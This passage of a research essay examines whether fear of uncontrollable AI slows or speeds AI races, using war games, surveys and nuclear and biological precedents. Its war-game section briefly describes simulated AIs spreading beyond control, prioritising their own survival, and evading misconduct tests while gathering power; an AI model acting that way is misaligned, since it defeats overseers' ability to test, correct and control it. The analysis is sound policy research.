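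Restraint fully protected these players, yet they took as many risks at 90% as at 60%, which makes their failure to respond to the higher risk more striking in one respect. One might expect even less restraint when holding back offers little protection.

A shared catastrophe would also create motives that the game lacks. It would harm people who never agreed to play, and some players might refuse to risk that on moral grounds. Each player would want to stop the other from racing and so would have a reason to seek an agreement, but the volunteers could not negotiate. They also had no reason to think the world would be safer if they won instead of their rival, so the main argument for racing out of fear could not arise.

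The players also knew the exact odds and stood to lose a few pounds, while AI developers disagree about whether the danger exists. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people in a competition may not slow down when told of a risk to themselves, but it provides little evidence about the effect of fear of losing control of AI.

### Officials facing a rogue AI

War games can include people who have made real decisions about national security. In a tabletop exercise, players take on roles such as secretary of state and talk through a crisis the organizers have written. RAND, an American research organization, runs a series of two-hour exercises about AGI. Over about a year it held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in them, according to Girven.

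The RAND scenario closest to the question is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of it, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's top national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

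The players' preferred response to China depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They recognized that they could hardly do both.

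This is some evidence that fear of an uncontrolled AI can make a rival look like a partner. But the players were responding to a disaster that had already happened, and containing it with China would not have required the United States to give up its lead in AI. They also learned for certain that an AI was responsible, whereas a real government might have to act on disputed evidence. Before they knew this, the possibility of further attacks inclined them toward more aggressive responses, so an ambiguous AI accident could make conflict between rivals more likely before anyone identified the cause.

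The exercise's main lessons concern tracing attacks, protecting infrastructure and preparing a response plan. Players wanted to shut down infected machines, but the exercise did not test whether officials would slow AI development. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet ministers in a simulated emergency. These exercises cover more governments, but they too are mainly practice in handling a crisis.

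Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, dealt more directly with the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their belief in that advantage is enough to explain this preference, without any fear of misalignment. Katzke and Futerman think the same belief should make a race look too dangerous to enter, but these players drew the opposite conclusion.

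### Games in which fear is part of the script

Some exercises let players build the dangerous technology as well as respond to it. In Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, players run governments such as those of the United States and China, or AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. The game's three lead facilitators drew lessons from sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Every role comes with the aim of developing radically transformative AI, so players don't decide whether to enter the race. The lessons also rest on the facilitators' recollections, and no comparison group played without the danger.

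The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs games based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Adler, an AI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*. One player was the US president, another was the whole AI safety community, and Adler was the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months. The AI's values were set by a dice roll, which in this session meant that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

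Two other AI Futures games are more informative because the organizers varied which government feared AI. In one, they made the American leadership far more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect it to be in reality. The United States led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, they made the Chinese leadership the worried and competent one instead. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won that game easily.

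China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care much about an AI takeover. The United States had more computing power and more international influence. In the game where it proposed the pause, China welcomed almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, since it would probably lose the race otherwise. These outcomes suggest that fear slows a race mainly when the leader feels it, because a country that is behind can stop work without delaying the frontier.

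The comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one session of each kind. The China game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. Other players might have found a way to win.

The two games also do not show how people react when they learn that a system may be misaligned. The organizers wrote the fear into the roles, so the games can show what a frightened government might achieve, but not whether evidence would frighten it. In the China game, the American companies tested for flagrant misconduct. The AI avoided such misconduct while it gathered power by other means, so the tests missed the problem and the companies never had to decide whether to stop a model that had failed a test.

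In another AI Futures game, all of the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligent successors because they doubted that they could control them. This is a good example of the restraining effect, although human players made the decision for the AIs.

The organizers' views may influence such games, because organizers decide how dangerous the AI is and whether a pause works. The AI Futures Project publicly recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It could still run a fair game, but a pause succeeding in its own scenario is weak evidence that a pause would succeed elsewhere.

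A more revealing exercise would give similar groups the same scenario, but add an ambiguous warning about misalignment for half of them. Players could continue, pause alone or seek a deal, and would lose part of their lead if they paused. If the groups with the warning paused more often, that would be evidence of a restraining effect. However, the players' choices would have no real consequences, and they would not face the voters, companies and generals who might object to a real president's decision.

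### What the public fears

Surveys reach far more people than war games, but knowing what people fear is not enough to predict what they would choose. Someone can fear misaligned AI, which is a reason to slow down, and also fear that a hostile country will build AI first, which is a reason to hurry. A survey can show which fear is stronger only if it makes respondents choose between slowing down and hurrying.

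Respondents to the survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) rated how likely an AI arms race between the United States and China was to lead to military conflict, and how serious the effects would be. They also rated how likely an advantage in AI was to shift global power toward authoritarian governments, and how much "losing an AI race" would affect society. Someone who gave every one of these dangers the highest score might want a treaty or might want to win at any cost, and the scores alone would not show which.

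The wording also matters because asking about "losing" implies that a race exists and that the respondent's country is in it. The question also ties defeat to authoritarian rule, so a high score could reflect fear of a foreign government, of the AI it builds, or of both. The answers Chalmers got at West Point have the same ambiguity.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a larger and more recent survey that covers both leading AI powers. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. The survey was about military AI, and its questions also covered general attitudes to AI, opposition to letting machines kill without human control, support for military force, and trust in the major powers. A person can oppose autonomous weapons and still want their own country to build the most capable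 AI, so opposition to these weapons does not imply support for slower AI development.

The survey's questions about trust would still be useful in a study of racing. Its designers expected trust in Russia, the United States or China to matter most where that country is an immediate security concern. If the same is true of AI development, a warning about misaligned AI could have different effects in Taiwan and Spain. People who feel threatened by a neighbor may worry more about who builds the AI than about whether anyone can control it.

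### Does calling it a race change the answer?

Politicians often describe AI development as a race when they argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal analysis, treats this language as a political tool that weakens both domestic rules and international agreements. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulations. The quotation shows how politicians use the idea of a race, but not that the idea changes anyone's mind, because a senator who already opposes regulation has good reason to pick an argument that sounds patriotic.

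A survey experiment could separate the two. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read one of four short texts and then ask all of them whether their country should speed up or slow down:

| | No mention of a rival | A rival is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning about loss of control** | Text 1 | Text 2 |
| **Warning about loss of control** | Text 3 | Text 4 |

Comparing the first two texts would show whether the idea of a race makes people want to hurry, but they could want to hurry without fearing misaligned AI. The crucial comparison is between the two texts that mention a rival, only one of which includes the warning. If the warning made readers more eager to speed up, fear of losing control would be adding to the race. If it made them more willing to slow down, that fear would be restraining the race, even with a rival close behind.

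A survey experiment of this kind would show how a message changes stated preferences, which matters where voters influence AI policy. It could not show what a company or government would do if a pause threatened its lead. Respondents give up nothing by ticking "slow down", unlike an employee who signs an open letter against an employer. Even an official who answers sincerely may choose differently after being briefed that a rival is about to finish first.

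## The historical record on nuclear weapons

The people who built the first nuclear weapons faced such choices in real life. They feared that a rival would get the weapon first, and for a time they also feared that it would start a reaction nobody could stop. The fear of a runaway reaction is the closer parallel to the fear of losing control of AI, while the fear of a rival's bomb resembles the fear of a hostile country's AI.

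### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller described a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would fuse light nuclei and release far more energy. He then asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each reaction set off others, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere.

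Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation there. RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017) quotes Compton's memoir, which plainly describes the restraining effect of fear. Compton concluded that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made", and he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

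The fear led physicists to calculate the risk but not to delay the work. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, said he worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer had decided to continue while they assessed the risk, because they feared that Germany was building a bomb too.

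Giving up the American bomb on Compton's principle would have saved humanity only if Germany also gave up or failed. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that if Teller was right, a secret German program could have caused the same disaster. As in Tan's model of the AI race, the catastrophe would have struck both sides whoever caused it. But the physicists could find out whether the danger existed before anyone tested a bomb.

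### How good was the check?

A fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, called Trinity. They called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If the safety factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that every reaction released the maximum possible energy. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at tens of billions of degrees. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment published by Horgan, describes this as far hotter than any bomb the physicists were considering.

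The 1946 report ended less confidently than people usually remember. In its last lines, which Wellerstein quotes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, it called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a paper in 1943, but Wellerstein has not seen it, so it is unclear how closely the 1946 argument matches the one that reassured people before Trinity.

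When the first bomb went off, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s, without being told directly why it was needed. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Another group redid the theory in 1951, at Teller's request, and reached essentially the same conclusion. By 1979 scientists could say that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

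Ord still criticizes how the scientists made the decision. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people checking the danger wanted the bomb to work. He would have liked a second team to analyze the problem independently, and another to make the best case for stopping. He compares the calculation with one for the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when the same laboratory expected 5 megatons and got three times as much because it had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. A threefold error would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but not the much larger margin at temperatures a bomb could reach. His criticism of the procedure is convincing even though the scientists' answer was right.

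The common claim that Compton accepted a small probability of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and later writers disagree on what it said. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. In the Nautilus version, he set a limit of three in a million beforehand, about nine times as high. Bethe denied that there had been any such figure and called ignition "simply impossible". According to the Nautilus article, it is also doubtful how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of his quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

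Bethe's certainty may have grown over time. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that he later played down the concerns of 1945. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. Teller was then promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the old uncertainty look worse than the new one.

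A more cautious view from the physicist Percy Bridgman reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military chief, in March 1946, before an underwater test. Bridgman objected to any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe". He worried mainly that weak evidence of safety would turn the public against science. Wellerstein found no clear sign that the warning changed the tests.

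The only hint that fear of an uncontrollable chain reaction might have stopped a nuclear program comes from Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a chain reaction under control with certainty. Speer wrote that he got no final answer, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, lists this uncertainty among three reasons why Germany decided against a major bomb program in 1942. Nautilus rejects that explanation and says that the German physicists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war. Speer's account fits the second explanation better, because it describes Hitler as already seeing little profit in the project and joking about the danger.

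### The race against a German bomb

Fear of a rival had much more influence on the Allies. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, wrote the memorandum that started the British program. They argued that no shelter would protect people from a German atomic bomb, so Britain needed its own as a counter-threat, even if it never meant to attack with it. Frisch later explained that the idea for the bomb was reasonably obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

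The physicist Leo Szilard first tried to keep nuclear research secret and then promoted the bomb, both times to stop Germany from having the weapon alone. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. When other scientists discovered fission, he urged his colleagues not to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish but went along with the majority, while a team in Paris published anyway in 1939. That same year, Szilard helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb through a letter signed by Albert Einstein.

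Fear of a German bomb made American physicists want one, but the government did not pay for a huge program until it had better evidence that a bomb would work. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three, though the physicists had feared a German bomb throughout. The big change came after a British report on how to build a bomb reached the American scientists, some months after the head of the American program had filed it away.

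*Are you really in a race?* calls the race a mistake, because Germany had dropped out by mid-1942. The essay suggests that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Without it, they might have arrived only after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control them might have been easier. Ord thinks racing was reasonable, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the bomb and so had the industrial capacity to build one. He also notes that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German program. Both views can be right, since the scientists had good reason to start but needed to keep checking whether they still had a competitor.

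The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 they found that it had four, while the United States had about forty. But governments can also underestimate a rival. The United States had expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first atomic bomb, but it took four years.

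### After Germany dropped out

By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there was no German bomb. If fear of Germany had still been driving the project, work should have slowed then. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Germany and left at the end of that year, but his colleagues stayed. Rotblat later recalled that some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers.

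Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, found that virtually no scientist challenged building the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. The project had "taken on a larger momentum", they write. Oppenheimer's explanation was simpler. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they build it first and argue about its use afterward (quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb*, 2019). The government had also told scientists to stay out of policy. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman about using the bomb against Japan, but James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, opposed the petition and it never reached the president. Byrnes had told Szilard at an earlier meeting that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

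According to CERN Courier, Compton, who had been willing to give up the bomb to save the atmosphere, was among those who advised using it immediately. Once calculations had removed his fear of ignition, he no longer had that reason to hold back. Wei Dai expects the same pattern with AI, where solving a visible safety problem removes a reason to wait. Compton's restraint was removed without increasing the risk of ignition because the calculations were correct, but they did nothing about the danger of nuclear war.

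The German case is good evidence that fear of a rival can start a race, but by 1945 the race no longer depended on that fear. That should worry anyone who plans to hurry now and slow down once the rival is no longer a threat.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb's power seemed to have no upper limit, which gave some officials a reason to seek agreement with the Soviet Union. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, hoped that the prospect of such a weapon would persuade Roosevelt to consider international control. In May 1945 Conant proposed both an all-out research program and, "with equal priority", an international armament commission. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the attempts at control between 1944 and 1951. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they conclude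 that existential danger can win broad support for radical schemes, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American advisers called for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In October the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it, though its members gave different reasons. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never build the weapon. They feared it could become an instrument of genocide, believed atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack, and hoped American restraint would set an example.

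The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought other countries could detect a test that broke the pledge. Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did. This is how a player in a trust dilemma reasons, whereas the majority wanted the United States to refrain regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

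None of them feared that the bomb would act against its owners. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that the danger lay not in "physical nature but in human behavior". In AI terms, this is closer to fear of misuse than fear of losing control.

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists did not belong to a fixed camp:

| | During the war | Late 1945 | Early 1947 to September 1949 | October 1949 |
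|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oppenheimer** | For | Against | For, with doubts | Against, even if the Soviet Union built it |
| **Fermi** | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviet Union built it |
| **Teller** | For | For | For | For |

Scientists reacted in opposite ways to the same news of the Soviet test. Oppenheimer and Conant turned against the hydrogen bomb soon after the test, while Ernest Lawrence, who had opposed the bomb on moral grounds in 1945, campaigned for it.

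On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the United States would try to build a hydrogen bomb. By one official's account, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. The committee's objections had delayed the decision by three months at most. They probably delayed the bomb itself by less, because nobody had a workable design until Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. The first full test followed in November 1952.

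The Soviet Union probably would not have followed an American example of restraint. Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before the American debate. They tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a more powerful two-stage design in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on both, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness, and would have carried on.

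Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the United States could safely have waited anyway. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was far weaker than the American one of 1952, and the large American stock of atomic bombs would have protected the country while it caught up. Sakharov's testimony is evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence about the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because the United States never offered one, and Stalin died before either side had a hydrogen bomb it could readily use.

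### How far the cases carry over to AI

Both supporters and opponents of a race to build AGI cite the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman reply that the case for a race works only if superintelligence, like the atomic bomb, is a single development that changes the balance of power almost at once. If AI instead strengthens militaries gradually, rivals can keep up, and being first is worth less.

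*Are you really in a race?* uses the same history as a warning. The essay predicts that people who worry about AI safety may one day persuade themselves that they face an "AGI gap" and campaign for a sprint to AGI. It compares AI safety circles to RAND during the missile scare, when analysts worked seventy-hour weeks on secret studies, believing they were saving the world. Daniel Ellsberg and a colleague did not join RAND's generous retirement plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The comparison shows how sincere people can misjudge a rival, but it does not show whether anyone is misjudging China now.

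Ord draws many lessons from the bomb but also lists reasons to be careful with them. The Allies were fighting a total war, the bomb was a weapon from the start, and governments ran the programs, whereas companies may lead AI development. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* calls the bomb "purely a device of death". AI has enormous commercial uses, so its developers have reasons to continue that the bomb's builders did not have, even if nobody fears a rival.

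Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in how easily one country can check on another. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that past agreements succeeded when inspectors could make such distinctions. Rendall and colleagues are less optimistic, noting that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Without a reliable way to check, countries would find it harder to trust the kind of mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted.

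Rendall and colleagues see loss of control as the new danger in an AI race, since earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war. The nearest nuclear precedent is the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but physicists could settle that question by calculation. The forces between nuclei were, in the words of the project's official history, "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics". Developers have no comparable theory of what a trained AI system will do. An AI system, unlike a bomb or the atmosphere, may also have aims and behave differently when someone is testing it.

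The physicists who asked in 1942 whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere got a reassuring answer quickly and with little effort, so nobody had to decide whether to build the bomb despite that risk. AI developers may have to decide whether to proceed while the risk is still uncertain. The nuclear scientists came closest to that position in 1946, when they called for further work and better data in a report. The United States tested more bombs in 1948, before scientists at Oak Ridge had made the measurements.

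## The historical record on biological research

Biologists have several times stopped work and then looked for data, whereas the physicists of 1946 called for better data while bomb tests went on. Biology is also closer to AI than nuclear physics is in one respect, because a microbe can multiply and spread after its makers have lost control of it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was doing this with genes from a tumor virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he held off because he could not be certain he and his staff were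 safe.

Others carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Alarmed scientists took the matter to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for help. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although the request covered the kind of work they had just pioneered.

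Many scientists protested the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but the National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed". Time's *Doomsday* compares it to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic data from Germany, which failed when the team in Paris published. The biologists had an easier task because they knew of no enemy racing them and nobody had a product to sell yet.

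The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued the rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, up to airlocks and showers on the way out. Some also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The rules still banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that ban as a precedent for restricting AI research.

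Legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA, but none passed. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants and amend them as researchers gained experience. Within a few years, that experience showed that the dangers were minimal. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes this history as proof that scientists can regulate themselves.

Scientists can hold back research they fear, at least briefly and when little money is involved. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research required a sacrifice from people who were ahead in their field, and their rivals stopped too, but it delayed only some kinds of work. The timing also helped, because commercial interest was still growing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, the organizers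 would have had to persuade investors as well as professors.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He warned that their effects could be uncontrollable and might include global epidemics, so fear of losing control was part of the official case. But the country could do without these weapons because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The government finished destroying its stocks in mid-1971, according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland. Britain had already given up its own biological weapons without announcing it, perhaps in the late 1950s.

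Britain had also drafted a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The historian Milton Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own weapons program.

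The Soviet biological weapons program began in the 1920s and continued at least into the 1990s, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In *Biohazard*, Alibek describes more than forty sites run by an agency that posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise, where he was first deputy chief. Weapons scientists created anthrax that resisted several antibiotics, the kind of work Berg's committee had asked scientists worldwide to postpone. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that the Kremlin still rebuffed Western protests after a leading Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

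Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, think that at least some Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. After 1969, American intelligence spread false stories of a secret American program, partly through a Soviet general who was working for the United States. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports the historians' conclusion that Soviet officials, at a minimum, appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was doing the same.

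This explains only part of what happened, because the program was decades older than the false stories. The Soviet Union's accusations of American germ warfare are not good evidence that it believed them either. The CISSM presentation cites 1953 Central Committee documents explaining that the Korean War accusations were fraudulent. A government that invents such charges may privately believe some of them, but no one can tell which from its speeches.

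Even so, this history is discouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example. The United States really did stop, but its rival may have doubted that, partly because American intelligence gave it reason to. Without inspections, neither side could check on the other, and in a trust dilemma, one side's restraint gives the other a reason to wait only if the other can see it.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

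Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic. In 2012, after two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, researchers stopped such work for a year (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

The next pause came from the government. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017). On October 17, 2014, the White House and the health department stopped new funding for experiments meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. They also asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily, Scientific American reported at the time in *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease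 Research*. The pause halted 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

The federal pause in funding for potentially risky influenza research lasted a little over three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, the plan from the start was to end it when a new policy was adopted. In December 2017, the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, and the NIH began funding the work again without anyone first having to show that the experiments had become safer.

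Policy has since become stricter. A presidential order suspended federally funded work of this kind in May 2025, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) introduced a permanent prohibition. The prohibition covers research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or reviving an extinct one. An independent panel reviews borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

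The prohibition applies only where there is federal funding. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks. It also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Some provisions, such as a ban on funding any life sciences research in countries of concern, have more to do with rivalry than with accidents.

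Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Their objection resembles the argument for racing to build AI. They also fear a catastrophe, but they expect it to come from nature and want careful laboratories to study the danger first. Fear of a pandemic can be a reason to do this research as well as to stop it.

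### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses that kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. If it escaped, it could cause unstoppable infections in people, animals and plants.

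Scientists warned of the dangers of mirror cells as early as 1992, but the warnings had little effect on funding. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a $4 million grant that the US National Science Foundation made in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

A second warning had far more influence. On December 12, 2024, an international group published a 299-page technical report and asked funders and scientists to stop working toward mirror bacteria, according to the American immunologists' association AAI (2025). Several members of the group had previously hoped to create such bacteria, as the research institute JCVI notes. They had no rival to placate and no regulator forcing them, so their change of mind is unusually clear evidence that fear restrained them. They also gave up little by stopping, since they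 expected mirror life to take another 10 to 30 years.

Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have ruled out funding mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland found no sign of a formal one in February 2026. The American policy of July 2026 goes further than most of these steps because it explicitly bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

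Scientists still disagree about how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, the structure that would build mirror proteins. It could help manufacture drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, considers a broad moratorium on early research premature, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Others doubt the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. Researchers can test both points without building a mirror organism, and a British think tank is offering grants for such tests.

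Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, says in the same article that agreement has been fairly easy so far because mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous." Researchers can give up the bacteria and keep the molecules, but an AI company has no such option if the abilities that make a model valuable also make it hard to control.

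### Comparing the cases

| | Size of the prize | Who had to stop | Checking compliance | Who would be harmed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | Scientific, with commercial value just emerging | A small research field | Fairly easy, through colleagues and grants | Laboratory staff |
| **Biological weapons** | Military, and more tempting to the Soviet Union than to the United States | A few governments | Very hard without inspections | The enemy, or staff and neighbors after a leak |
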